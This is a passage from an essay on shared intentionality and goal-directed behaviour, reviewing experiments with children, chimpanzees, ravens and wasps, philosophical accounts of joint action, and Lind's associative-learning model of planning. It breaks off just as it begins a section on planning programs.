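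| How Lena regards Omar | Her goal | If Omar drops the scissors | If she finds she can open the box alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a rival | To open the box before he does | She lets him look for them | She opens it |
| As a tool | To have the box open | She helps him find them | She opens it |
| As a partner | That they open it together | She helps him find them | She waits for him, or asks him first |

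Helping someone doesn't show whether the helper treats them as a partner or a tool, because people look after their tools too. An experimenter can learn more by making the other person unnecessary for reaching the goal.

### What makes an activity shared

Two strangers on a crowded pavement may adjust to each other's pace to avoid colliding, but they aren't walking together. Michael Bratman, whose account of individual plans Tomasello had adopted, asked what two friends on a walk have that the strangers lack. *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists the three features in Bratman's 1992 answer: the partners respond to each other, are committed to the joint activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it.

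Bratman then described the intentions that would produce these features. As Carpenter (2009), in *Just How Joint Is Joint Action in Infancy?*, summarises them:

1. each partner intends that they perform the activity together;
2. each intends that they do so in accordance with, and because of, subplans that mesh;
3. all this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans mesh if the partners can carry them all out together. Lena's and Omar's subplans don't mesh if she wants to keep the box and he is about to slash it to pieces. They needn't agree on everything, since Lena may not care whether he uses scissors or a knife. Bratman also required a description of the activity that doesn't already imply cooperation. Otherwise he would be explaining cooperation by an intention to cooperate. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* sets out a later version, in which he added that the partners' intentions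 must depend on each other, so that Lena would give up hers if Omar gave up his.

Margaret Gilbert thinks acting together also creates obligations. If Omar turns down a side street halfway through their walk without a word, Lena is entitled to object. For Gilbert, this entitlement comes from a *joint commitment*, which the two made together and neither can cancel alone. Bratman (2008) explains that in her view the entitlement is not essentially moral.

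John Searle imagined people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. A ballet company performing in the park might make exactly the same movements, but each dancer would intend her run as her part of something *we* are doing. Searle held that such a *we-intention* can't be broken down into what each person intends individually and what she believes about the others.

Tomasello took the structure of his account mostly from Bratman, but added the psychological requirement that each partner understand both roles well enough to help with the other's or to swap. He took the idea of joint commitment from Gilbert. In his entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an exchange as short as "Want to?" and "Sure" entitles each partner to rebuke the other for not doing his part or for keeping more than a fair share. He took from Searle the idea that groups create facts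 by collectively accepting them, as with money and marriage. Unlike Searle, though, he analysed the shared goal as consisting of goals that each partner has about the other's goals, which is closer to Bratman's view.

### Partners and groups

Tomasello later distinguished two forms of shared intentionality. *Joint intentionality* connects particular partners, such as Lena and Omar. *Collective intentionality* connects the members of a cultural group, most of whom may never meet. Strangers can't negotiate every role from the beginning, so groups develop conventions, norms and institutions so that people know what to expect of one another. Lena and Omar can agree between themselves who cuts, but Omar can pay a shopkeeper he has never met only because their group treats certain pieces of paper as money.

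Tomasello thinks that children acquire collective intentionality at about three. Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), in *Rethinking Human Development and the Shared Intentionality Hypothesis*, agree that three-year-olds understand norms but doubt that children of this age connect those norms with a group. A child whose mother shows her how to prepare a potato may conclude that this is how one prepares potatoes, without thinking that people elsewhere do it differently.

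They also doubt that children of this age understand rivalry, which matters because Tomasello thinks that collective intentionality evolved while human groups were competing for resources. Priewasser and colleagues (2013) had children race an opponent to fill a stick with beads. To win, a child had to take beads from a pile that the opponent also needed. Children under four or five didn't see this and attended only to their own sticks. This is good evidence that three-year-olds don't compete strategically, but a child could know that they belong to a group without knowing how to beat another group.

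### Swapping roles

An infant who understands both roles in a joint activity should be able to take either. In *Role reversal imitation and language in typically developing infants and children with autism*, Carpenter, Tomasello and Striano (2005) tested this with infants aged 12 and 18 months. In some trials, an adult did something to her own body to see whether the infant would do the same to his own. In others, she did something to the infant to see whether he would do it back to her. Many infants of both ages reversed roles in both ways.

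Trials with an object were harder for the younger infants. An adult held out a basket, and the infant put a toy in it. The adult then placed the basket in front of the infant and held the toy herself. Some 12-month-olds, and more 18-month-olds, held out the basket and looked at her as if waiting for her to put the toy in.

An infant who holds out a basket may only be copying what the adult did with it, but then he would have no reason to look at her expectantly. Tomasello and colleagues took the look as a sign that he understood her role while playing his own. However, someone who uses another person as a tool also has to know what that person will do, so swapping roles is better evidence that infants understand the means than that they share the goal.

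Adults may also keep these early games going. In a commentary published with Tomasello and colleagues' paper, Brownell, Nichols and Svetlova objected that the paper drew only on play between infants and adults. Twelve-month-olds who know each other look at or vocalise to one another less than once an hour, and cooperative play between children of the same age emerges only at 20 to 24 months. If infants had a general motive to share goals, one would expect to see more of it when they are with each other.

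### When the partner stops

In *Cooperative activities in young children and chimpanzees* (2006), Warneken, Chen and Tomasello tested whether children treat a joint activity as a commitment. Children of 18 and 24 months worked with an adult on two problems, such as getting an object out of an apparatus, and played two games with no reward, such as bouncing a block together on a small trampoline. Each task needed two people, and the adult suddenly stopped partway through.

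Every child tried at least once to get him to start again, for example by pointing at the apparatus or pushing it toward him. In about half the trials, the children mainly waited for him or tried to bring him back, and in the rest they mainly gave up or tried to do the task alone. After getting the object out, almost all of them put it back at some point and did the task again, so they weren't working only for the object.

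Three young chimpanzees did the same tasks with a human partner. They took little interest in the games, and none tried to bring the partner back. However, the sample was very small, and chimpanzees may behave differently with a person than with another chimpanzee.

Carpenter also points out that, since each task needed two people, a child might have called the adult back because she wanted to see the block bounce and couldn't do it alone. Gräfenhain and colleagues therefore used games that a child could play alone or with a partner. In one, pressing two levers made toy rabbits hop up inside a box, and one player could press both. With some children, an adult proposed playing together and started once they agreed. With others, she came over and played alongside them without any agreement. In both cases the adult then stopped playing.

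Most of the three-year-olds who had made an agreement waited for the adult or tried to bring her back, although they could have continued without her. Most of those who had made no agreement kept playing. Two-year-olds often waited or tried to bring her back whether or not they had made an agreement. They may have thought that anyone playing beside them was playing with them, or they may just have liked company.

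The adult had also played differently with the two groups, so the three-year-olds may have been responding to her style of play and not to the agreement. In a second experiment, three- and four-year-olds played beside an adult after inviting her to join or after she announced that she would like to play. Another adult then tempted them away with a more attractive game. Children who had invited the first adult were more likely than the others to tell her they were leaving, or to hand her their tool before they went.

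The farewells are harder to explain by the child's own interests, since saying goodbye did not help her get to the new game. Carpenter writes that the play was identical in the two conditions, but in the agreement condition the adult also reminded the children that they were playing together. The reminder may have prompted some of the farewells. Children may also have learned that it is rude to walk away from a guest, a kind of obligation that does not necessarily come from a shared goal.

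A commitment should also keep a partner working once she has what she wanted. Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, gave pairs of children an apparatus that took two to operate. One child could get her reward early, and the other would get his only if she kept working. Three-and-a-half-year-olds readily kept working, but two-and-a-half-year-olds did not, although a second study confirmed that they understood the task. The older children helped less readily if they hadn't been collaborating beforehand, so general kindness doesn't fully explain what they did.

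### Whether Bratman asks too much of toddlers

Strict common knowledge requires endless layers of knowledge, in which Lena knows that Omar knows that she knows, and so on. A one-year-old seems unlikely to think this way. The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2005 that infants act jointly but lack the understanding of other minds that Bratman's conditions require. She proposed that they rely instead on simpler skills, which are recognising the intention in a movement as someone makes it, checking an adult's reaction to something new, and attending to an object together with an adult.

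Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) went further and counted as joint action any interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate in space and time to change their surroundings. This definition easily includes infants, but it also includes Lena using Omar as a tool. Carpenter rejects it because it leaves out the shared goal.

She replies to Tollefsen that one-year-olds understand more than philosophers had supposed. In an experiment by Moll and colleagues (2008), an adult asked 14-month-olds for one of three objects without making clear which. The infants worked it out from what they and the adult had experienced together with each object, not from what either had seen alone. In another experiment, by Liebal and colleagues (2009), 14-month-olds were putting things away in a basket with an adult. When the adult pointed to one more object, they put that in too, but they rarely did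 so when the person pointing hadn't been tidying up with them.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that infants keep track of what "we" have done, which is more than attending to the same thing at the same moment. Carpenter doesn't claim that this is common knowledge with all its layers. Her case is weaker on meshing subplans, because her evidence that infants understand another person's choice of plan comes from the lamp and toy dog experiments, whose results have proved fragile. She concedes that nobody knows whether children under three understand commitments.

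In his later work, Bratman presented his conditions as sufficient for acting together, so a toddler who acts jointly in a simpler way without meeting them all would not refute them. Tomasello and colleagues allow for such a case. They think that from about 9 to 12 months, when infants roll balls and stack blocks with adults, the two may share a goal without yet coordinating their plans, though they call the evidence "less than fully compelling". It comes mainly from observations by Ross and Lollis (1987) of infants whose adult partner stopped playing. From about nine months, the infants tried to get the adult to resume, and from about 14 months they sometimes also took the adult's turn.

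The thinner accounts seem right for one-year-olds, provided they still include a shared goal. They can't explain why a child of three and a half goes on working for her partner's reward.

### Hunting in the treetops

Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Côte d'Ivoire hunt red colobus monkeys, which live 40 to 50 metres up and can sit on branches too thin to hold a chimpanzee. Where the treetops form a continuous cover, a single hunter has little chance of cornering a monkey. *Cooperative Hunting Roles among Tai Chimpanzees* (Boesch, 2002) describes four roles. A *driver* follows the monkeys to keep them moving in one direction, without trying to catch any. A *blocker* climbs a tree to close off an escape route. A *chaser* runs after a monkey as fast as he can. An *ambusher* works out where the monkeys are going and hides there before they arrive.

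Boesch called a chimpanzee hunt collaborative if the hunters played different roles that complemented each other. Such hunts were common at Taï but not at two sites in Tanzania.

| Site | Hunts by one chimpanzee | Hunts by a group | Collaborative group hunts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taï | 52 | 274 | 211 (77%) |
| Gombe | 55 | 31 | 6 (19%) |
| Mahale | 14 | 37 | 0 |

At Gombe the trees are only about 15 metres high, and a chimpanzee hunting alone succeeds half the time, so he has little to gain from partners. At Taï, Boesch recorded 1,402 moves by males in 248 hunts, of which 40% were driving, 27% chasing and 21% ambushing. Every male played all four roles at some point, and the more difficult ones took about 20 years to learn. In eight cases, five of them involving a male named Brutus, a hunter seemed to anticipate how another chimpanzee's next move would change the monkeys' path.

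Tomasello and colleagues didn't accept this as evidence of a shared goal. They thought each chimpanzee assesses the chase from moment to moment and does what is best for itself, as lions and wolves do. If other hunters have already covered the left and the right, a hungry chimpanzee does best to go to the remaining gap. It would look like a blocker to an observer, even though no chimpanzee had a plan that included blocking.

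Boesch replied in a commentary that selfish hunters wouldn't behave like this. Drivers make 1% of the captures and ambushers 11%, while chimpanzees that follow the hunt from the ground make 81%. A driver gets about a third as much meat as the chimpanzee that makes the capture. A selfish chimpanzee should therefore wait on the ground or lay an ambush, and group hunts should be rare, but the Taï chimpanzees hunt about 250 times a year. Boesch compared them to a football team, whose defenders seldom score. He acknowledged, though, that footballers sometimes plan their moves and that nobody had seen chimpanzees do so.

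The figures don't rule out self-interest. Suppose the captor's share of meat is worth 3, the driver's is worth 1, and a hunt without a driver fails. Every chimpanzee would rather be the captor, but if nobody else drives, it gets 1 by driving and 0 otherwise. Samuni, Preis and colleagues (2018), in *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees*, found that hunters are more likely than bystanders to receive meat, however much either begs. They took this as support for the view that the hunting is cooperative. It does explain why cooperation can last, but it also gives each hunter a selfish reason to join in. It would be more revealing to know how the others react when a hunter gives up halfway, since they have grounds for complaint only if they were hunting as partners.

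### Handing over a tool and taking leave

In 2005, Tomasello and colleagues wrote that no published experiment had shown chimpanzees collaborating in different, complementary roles, and that it was "almost unimaginable" for two of them to carry something together spontaneously. *Chimpanzees' strategic helping in a collaborative task* (2013), by Melis and Tomasello, later showed that chimpanzees can collaborate in such roles. Pairs of chimpanzees were given an apparatus that provided food only if each used a different tool, and one member of the pair started with both tools. Ten of the 12 chimpanzees handed one over, and they chose the tool their partner needed in 73% of trials.

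A chimpanzee that knows which tool its partner needs must understand something about the partner's role. This removes one of the differences that Tomasello and colleagues had proposed. But the chimpanzee needed the partner's work to get its own food, so this understanding doesn't establish a shared goal. Lena would also pick up Omar's scissors if she were only using him to reach her own goal.

Lack of motivation may limit chimpanzees' cooperation more than lack of understanding does. In *Intentional Communication and Comprehension of the Partner's Role in Experimental Cooperative Tasks*, Hirata, Morimura and Fuwa (2010) suggest that captive chimpanzees may be able to cooperate but seldom have a reason to. Wild chimpanzees mostly eat fruit and other plants, which they can gather alone.

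Apes spend time together for reasons other than food, including play and grooming. In *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* (2021), Heesen and colleagues analysed 1,242 natural play and grooming interactions among captive chimpanzees and bonobos. The apes often looked at each other and exchanged signals before starting and before parting. Bonobos did so before parting in 92% of interactions, and chimpanzees in 86%.

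The evidence that a farewell reflects commitment is stronger for three-year-olds than for apes. Gräfenhain and colleagues compared children who had made an agreement with children who hadn't, and the difference between them pointed to a commitment. Heesen and colleagues observed apes' natural behavior and had no such comparison. An ape might signal before it leaves because an abrupt departure could alarm or annoy its companion. Heesen and colleagues distinguished the process of entering and leaving a joint activity, which they observed, from a feeling of obligation, which they could not observe.

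### The argument from culture

In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Tomasello replies to such findings in general that if great apes really do share goals, commitments and conventions, it is unclear why they haven't created tools and practices like those of humans. In his theory, shared intentionality allowed human culture to accumulate, so any other species that had it should have accumulated culture too.

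The reply assumes that shared intentionality is enough for such a culture, but it may only be necessary. Chimpanzees, for example, tend to copy results more than methods, which may make their techniques hard to improve over generations. Apes might also share goals only briefly and with familiar companions, as Lena and Omar did over the box, and lack the collective norms that Tomasello himself thinks a culture needs. The absence of ape institutions is a better argument against collective intentionality in apes than against joint intentionality.

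Language is another possible source of shared intentionality. In a response printed in Tomasello's *Why We Cooperate* (2009), the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argued that young infants and other animals understand individuals both as agents with goals and as social partners, but don't combine the two. Language may let children combine them, in which case shared intentionality would be a product of language rather than its source. She cited evidence that the two kinds of understanding develop separately. Ten-month-olds follow a person's gaze to an object and notice which object the person reaches for, but they don't use the gaze to predict the reach.

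Tomasello and colleagues had argued for the opposite order. Infants point things out to others at about 12 months, before most of them can say much, and it is hard to see how a child could learn what a word means without first sharing attention with the speaker. Spelke's evidence doesn't refute this, because separate skills could also come together through practice in joint games. She granted that existing research didn't settle the question.

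Another difficulty is that the claim of human uniqueness has changed. Moll and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Tomasello, note that critics accuse him of "raising the bar" by looking for human uniqueness at ever higher levels as apes turn out to have more skills. He was right to revise his view when chimpanzees proved to understand goals. But unless he specifies beforehand which ape behaviour would count as sharing a goal, no experiment can show that he is wrong. The method that Gräfenhain and colleagues used with the rabbits would be a reasonable choice. If a chimpanzee could get the food just as easily alone but still waited for the companion it had started with, and did not wait for one that had merely been working nearby, it would be hard to maintain that the companion was only a tool.

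## Do other animals separate goals from means?

An ape that never shares a goal with a companion may still keep its own goals apart from the means it uses to reach them. One can argue from three premises that some animals do:

1. A creature separates goals from means if it keeps a goal while changing its method, and drops the method once it has reached the goal or the goal is no longer worth reaching.
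2. Some animals do this in situations for which nobody has trained them.
3. No simpler explanation accounts for their behaviour as well.

The argument needs the last premise to exclude animals that only look as if they had a goal.

### Can a creature without language have a goal?

The American philosopher Donald Davidson would have rejected the argument from the start, because he thought that only creatures with language can think. To open a box intentionally in order to get food, an agent must believe that opening it will give access to the food. Davidson held that nobody can believe something without understanding that the belief could be false. Someone who is surprised to find no coin in her pocket, for example, realises that she was wrong to think there was one. He thought that a creature can grasp this difference between what it believes and what is true only by communicating with others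 in language. A rat doesn't do that, so on his view it has no beliefs and therefore no intentions.

Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, points out that Davidson excluded animals from agency by argument rather than by definition. He started from the ordinary idea of acting intentionally and argued that nobody could do this without other abilities, such as the ability to form beliefs. Steward accepts that animals may have nothing that deserves to be called belief, but she denies that this prevents them from being agents.

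Part of her evidence comes from infants, who seem to have an idea of agency before one of belief. Seven-month-olds look longer when one object makes another move without touching it, but not when one person does this to another. The psychologist Alan Leslie proposed that at about this age infants begin to see an agent as acting to bring something about. They start to ascribe beliefs only in their second year. For Leslie, "acting to bring about" describes an effort to change the physical world and doesn't require an attitude toward a proposition.

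This evidence concerns the observer's concept of an agent, which infants also apply to dots on a screen. It allows for agents without beliefs but can't show that rats are such agents. Steward partly recognises this, since she argues that adults' idea of agency makes sense without belief, whatever one concludes about infants.

Davidson's argument also has a weak step, because an animal can correct a mistake without thinking of it as a mistake. A lizard that lunges at an insect and misses has to register that it still has no insect, but it doesn't need the idea of a false belief to try again. Philosophers who study minimal forms of agency make a similar distinction between acting for a reason and considering that reason. A chimpanzee may use a stick to pull in a banana because the banana is out of reach, without considering whether this is a good reason to use a stick.

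Kelley argues that people use the concept of intentional action to pick out the behaviour most worth evaluating, and that this helps explain why they disagree about whether animals act intentionally. Some of the disagreement may therefore not be about animals' abilities, since two people could agree on everything a dog can do and still disagree about whether its behaviour calls for praise or blame.

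The first premise can be defended if it requires only a state inside the animal that stays the same while its actions change, and that stops producing those actions when they no longer serve any purpose. An animal could have such a state without having beliefs in Davidson's sense or comparing several plans before it acts, which Tomasello's intentional agents do.

### Apes that save tools

Many animals switch methods when one is blocked, but they may have learned each method separately. Researchers have therefore looked for animals that prepare for a future task before they can work on it.

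In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested bonobos and orangutans. The apes first learned to use a particular tool to get food out of an apparatus. The experimenters then locked the apparatus and gave each ape access to four tools, including the right one. After five minutes, the ape went to a waiting room, and the experimenters cleared away any tools it had left behind. An hour later, the ape returned and the apparatus was unlocked. It could get the food only if it had taken the right tool to the waiting room and brought it back.

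The apes did this more often than chance would predict. Scientific American's *Apes Able to Think Ahead* reports that an orangutan called Dokana succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts. After a 14-hour delay that included a night, she still succeeded more than half the time, and a bonobo called Kuno succeeded in 8 of 12 attempts. According to Science News' *Mental Leap*, one orangutan brought back the wrong tool and reshaped it until it worked, which is an example of keeping a goal while changing the means.

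An ape might carry a tool only because tools have led to food before. To test this, Mulcahy and Call removed the task but still rewarded apes that brought the right tool back. Two of the four apes in this test never brought it, and the other two seldom did. This suggests that the apes in the main experiments carried the tool because they had a use for it. But an ape that never brings the tool back can't discover that doing so earns a reward, so the test is weak evidence of what the reward would have taught it.

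An ape might also choose a tool because it is useful in general, as a cook might buy a good knife without having a meal in mind. William Roberts and Miranda Feeney raised this objection in 2009. In *Apes Produce Tools for Future Use*, Bräuer and Call (2015) tried to answer it by giving apes no ready-made tools. They tested 25 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans with an apparatus of eight clear tubes. An ape could use a stick to push a grape out of a tube, but couldn't get the stick back. Each ape had eight minutes to split two soft wooden boards into sticks, then only 120 or 50 seconds at the apparatus.

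In some trials every tube held a grape, so an ape needed eight sticks. In others only one tube held a grape, or the grapes lay on a table where the ape needed no stick. The apes mainly made sticks in advance when there were eight grapes in the tubes. If they had split boards merely because they had learned to value sticks, they should have done so equally often in all three cases. Even with eight grapes in the tubes, they prepared fewer than two sticks on average, and giving them less time with the apparatus didn't make them prepare more. They often got most of the grapes anyway, because they could make more sticks at the last moment, and skilful apes needed only 5 to 10 seconds per stick.

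The apes clearly adjusted what they made to the task. But the apparatus was in front of them throughout, and each ape had at least 15 trials of each kind. They could have learned that splitting boards is worthwhile when the tubes hold many grapes, without picturing what they would do eight minutes later.

A male chimpanzee at a zoo may have prepared further ahead. Before visitors arrived, he broke pieces of cement off his enclosure and hid them under hay, and he later threw them at people. This case is more striking than the one with the grapes because he had nobody to throw at when he made the projectiles, but it involves only one animal, and nobody tested him under controlled conditions. In one experiment, chimpanzees failed to save tokens they could have exchanged for food an hour later.

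### Ravens that choose a stone

In a 2007 experiment that Bräuer and Call describe, scrub jays seemed to plan for breakfast. The birds spent alternate mornings shut in a compartment with food and one without. When they could store food in the evening, they put most of it in the compartment without breakfast. In another version, each compartment offered a different breakfast, and the jays stored in each the food it would lack. Critics replied that jays rely on hiding food to survive, so they may have inherited an ability specific to this task.

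In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) therefore gave ravens two tasks unrelated to hoarding. A bird could open a box with a stone of the right size in one task, and exchange a token for food from a person in the other. Wild ravens don't habitually use tools, and nobody has seen them barter. The researchers tested five hand-raised birds, four on each task.

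The ravens first learned what the stone and the token were for, and had a chance to find out that other objects were useless. The next day, they saw the box with food in it but had no stone, and an experimenter then took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, the birds could choose one object from a tray with the stone and three useless objects. The box was returned 15 minutes after that. The bartering task followed the same pattern, except that in the first experiment the birds chose from three trays in a row.

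Later experiments lengthened the delay to 17 hours or added a piece of food to the tray. The bird could eat this food immediately, but it was less attractive than the reward the bird could later get with the stone or the token. The table shows how often the ravens chose the useful object.

| Delay before the object was useful | Food on the tray | Stone chosen | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 (89%) | 143 of 144 (99%) |
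| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 (94%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 (74%) | 41 of 56 (73%) |
| None | Yes | 42 of 42 (100%) | 56 of 56 (100%) |

The birds usually used what they had chosen. In the first experiment, they exchanged 111 of their 143 tokens and opened the box with the stone in 43 of 56 trials. In her ninth trial, one female found a way to open the box without a stone, so the researchers left her out of the later tool tests. She may be the most interesting bird in the study for the question of goals and means, because she replaced the method they had taught her with one of her own.

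Kabadayi and Osvath gave two reasons for thinking the ravens planned. All the birds chose the useful object in their very first trial on each task, before they could have learned from the test. They also chose it more often when they could use it immediately than when they had to wait. If the object had acquired a fixed value for the birds, the delay should have made no difference.

### The wasp and the cricket

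Behaviour that looks carefully planned can be rigid, and philosophers and cognitive scientists have for decades illustrated this with the digger wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes in as if to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the familiar version of the story, an experimenter did this forty times and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routines like this, and Dennett returned to the story repeatedly over 30 years.

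Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the experiment to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre reported forty repetitions with one wasp, and the others he tested in the same colony were just as persistent. But in another colony of the same species, he saw a wasp pull the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Her neighbours did the same, some sooner and some later. The next day, in a different place, he found wasps he could fool every time.

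People dropped these details as they retold the story. A popular biology book of 1931 described Fabre's forty repetitions, then reported in the same paragraph that George and Elizabeth Peckham had repeated the experiment with an American *Sphex*, which eventually dragged her prey straight into the burrow. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer who listed this book among his references, retold the story in 1963 without the Peckhams' result or Fabre's name. Cognitive scientists then quoted Wooldridge. Keijzer found that later experiments also had mixed results, and that many wasps stop making the extra visit after a few trials.

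He gives two reasons for the story's popularity. People can use it to argue either that human minds differ deeply from insect minds or that they are only more complicated versions of the same thing. The story also appeals to people's automatic tendency to sort things into agents and non-agents, since the wasp seems to move from one group to the other.

The wasps that broke the routine skipped a step while still pursuing the same result, as the first premise requires. But they may instead have stopped responding to an event that had occurred several times in a row, much as people stop noticing a ticking clock. The persistent wasps aren't clear evidence against goals either. Keijzer mentions that there can be practical reasons to repeat the visit, and a wasp that fetches her cricket from wherever it lies is already adjusting her movements to get it home. The second premise is about *some* animals,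 so even a perfectly rigid wasp wouldn't refute it, though she would show that behaviour can look goal-directed when it isn't.

### Morgan's canon

The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan turned this warning into a rule in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). The rule, now called Morgan's canon, is that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. Morgan's dog Tony could lift the latch of a garden gate with his head and let himself out. Morgan had watched him discover the movement by accident and improve with practice. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that Tony understood latches.

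Morgan's canon is a useful check against attributing human qualities to animals too readily, but it is less clear than it seems. It depends on ranking mental abilities from lower to higher, and a long list of learned responses isn't obviously simpler than one short plan. When a lower ability could explain a behavior, the canon is a reason not to credit the animal with a higher one yet, but it doesn't show that the animal lacks the higher ability. Morgan later added that the canon doesn't exclude a higher ability if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

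Applying the canon to apes and ravens requires an actual lower-level explanation that accounts for their results. Mulcahy and Call had argued that simple learning couldn't explain those results, as had Kabadayi and Osvath.

### A raven that only learns values

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, built such an explanation and ran it through both experiments on a computer. His simulated animal can't imagine the future. It remembers how valuable each situation is and how valuable it is to perform each action in each situation. Suppose it is in situation *S*, performs action *B* and ends up in situation *S*′. It then changes both memories:

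*v*(*S*, *B*) ← *v*(*S*, *B*) + α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *v*(*S*, *B*)]

*w*(*S*) ← *w*(*S*) + α[*u*(*S*′) + *w*(*S*′) − *w*(*S*)]

Here *v* is the learned value of the action, *w* is the learned value of a situation, *u* is the inborn value of something such as food, and α is the learning rate. The term *w*(*S*′) lets an action gain value by leading to a situation the animal has learned to value, even if no food follows immediately. Psychologists call this *conditioned reinforcement*. Dog trainers rely on it when they use a clicker, since a dog that has often heard a click before a treat will work for the click.

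Lind set the food's value at 6 and α at 0.2. Suppose a raven takes a token, sees the person who trades, and hands over the token for food. Suppose also that the learned values of the token and the sight of the person both start at 0. After the first exchange, the value of seeing the person rises to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. In the second exchange, taking the token leads to seeing the person, which is now worth 1.2, so the token's value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After 35 exchanges, the number the ravens had in training, the token is worth about 5.98, almost as much as the food.

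The value of *taking* the token also rises to about 5.98. Lind gave every action a starting value of 1 and assumed that each bird had tried the useless objects five times without reward, which reduces the value of taking one to 0.33. In his model, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If the tray holds the token and three useless objects, this simplified calculation gives a probability of about 0.99 that the raven will take the token on its first trial. The real ravens took it in 99% of their choices.

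First-trial success doesn't distinguish planning from learned values, because the birds could have acquired those values in training. The model can also explain success after a 17-hour delay, since memories of learned values last much longer than a day. Lind's simulated ravens also chose the useful object less often when they had to wait, as the real ones did. When there was a delay, taking the object led only to waiting instead of straight to a reward, which made taking it less valuable.

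Lind ran 500 simulated animals through each experiment with the same settings. The simulations reproduced the difference between the species, with the apes starting lower than the ravens because they had less training and no practice with the useless objects. When he removed *w* from the model, the simulated animals didn't learn to choose the tool and took the small piece of food instead. The earlier researchers were thus right that the simplest kind of learning couldn't explain their results, but wrong to think this ruled out all associative learning.

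### How well does the model fit?

Lind's model doesn't match the animals' behavior in every case. When the ravens had to resist a small piece of food in the token task, they took it in 15 of 56 trials, while his simulated birds almost never did. Lind acknowledged that the ravens' performance dropped more than the model's. The mismatch isn't decisive, because nobody had measured how much the ravens preferred one food to the other, and Lind had to guess that the better one was worth three times as much. A different guess might remove the mismatch, but a model is also harder to refute if its values can be adjusted afterwards.

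Lind's simulation matches the real apes least well in Mulcahy and Call's test without a task. The simulated apes brought the tool back more often than the real ones, which did so in only 2 of 16 trials in the data Lind used. He suggested that the gap would shrink if the model penalized carrying the tool more heavily, and that the apes may not have connected the tool with a reward that came so much later. Both suggestions are plausible, but this test was meant to separate planning from association, and planning predicted the result better.

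The model is also limited to a short, fixed list of actions, such as taking the tool, using it or doing nothing. It can't reshape a wrong tool, as one orangutan did, or find another way into the box, as the female raven did. Each of these is a single reported case, and either animal might have succeeded by trying things at random. But these cases most resemble a new means to an old goal, and Lind's simulations don't cover them. The simulations also don't cover the scrub jays, whose behaviour he attributes to inherited specialisation.

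Osvath and Kabadayi replied in 2018 to earlier critics, who had also suggested that the ravens relied on associative learning. They defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future that the animal can't currently perceive, in an area where it has no inherited predisposition. Lind pointed out that his model meets this definition without imagining anything. The definition specifies what a planner achieves but not how, so ravens could meet it without comparing possible futures.

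Lind's simulations support his conclusion that neither experiment rules out associative learning. He also made the stronger claim that the case for a special planning mechanism "has little support". But the two explanations predict roughly the same choices, so the question remains open. Morgan's canon is a reason to withhold planning as the explanation, but not a reason to believe that the animals relied on associative learning.

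An experiment could separate the two by changing what a tool does while the animal can't use it. Suppose a raven has learned to open a box with a stone and to exchange a token for food. With neither object in reach, it sees that the box no longer releases food when a stone falls in. It then chooses between a stone and a token in another room. A raven that works out what will happen should take the token. In Lind's model, the stone keeps its value until the bird picks one up and gets nothing for it. The researchers would have to withhold all rewards during the choices, as in devaluation experiments, whereas the ape and raven experiments rewarded correct choices throughout.

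### Rats, apes, corvids and insects

Rats have passed the kind of test that the apes and ravens still need. The devaluation experiments showed that rats' lever pressing can depend on a goal that changes separately from the action. They did not show that rats compare several plans, and they provide no evidence that rats ascribe goals to one another.

There is good evidence that apes adapt their means to a task, since they made sticks mainly when they had several grapes to push out. The evidence that they plan hours ahead is weaker, because learned values could explain most of it. Apes also provide the strongest evidence outside humans of understanding what others are trying to do, from the "unwilling or unable" test and various others, but this evidence doesn't bear on whether Lind is right about the tools.

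The ravens did at least as well as apes on similar tasks, although the ancestors of birds and mammals split about 320 million years ago. If ravens do plan, the ability probably evolved separately in ravens and apes, which Tomasello's account allows. The bartering task doesn't show that ravens understand people's goals, because a raven only has to know that a person gives food for a token. Scrub jays described in Scientific American hid their food again depending on whether other birds had watched them. This suggests that the jays keep track of who has seen the food, but it doesn't show that they understand what the other birds want.

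Insects are more flexible than the *Sphex* story implies. Some wasps skip an unnecessary step, and bumblebees that had watched another bee move a distant ball moved a nearer one instead. Neither experiment tested whether the insect would stop once the reward became worthless, so it remains unclear whether a goal or a set of cues controls the behaviour. The experiments also don't show whether insects understand another insect's goal, because the wasps weren't watching another insect and the bees already knew where the ball had to go.

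## Tests on planning programs and language-model agents

Experimenters can only infer whether a goal controls what a wasp or a raven does, but they don't need to infer this for some computer programs, whose designers stored the goal separately from the possible actions. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described an early program of this kind. It used *means-ends analysis*, which works backward from what is missing to an action that would supply it.

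Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, explains the method in terms of states and operators. A *state* is a situation that can arise while someone is solving a problem, and an *operator* is an action that turns one state into another. The program has a description of the goal state and a list of operators, with the conditions that each operator requires and the change it produces. It then goes through four steps:

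1. It compares the current state with the goal state and picks out the most important difference.
2. It looks for an operator that reduces this difference.
3. If the operator's conditions hold, it applies the operator.
4. If a condition is missing, it makes that condition a subgoal and starts again at step 1.

Anderson quotes an everyday example from a 1972 book by Newell and Simon. A father wants to take his son to nursery school, but his car won't work.

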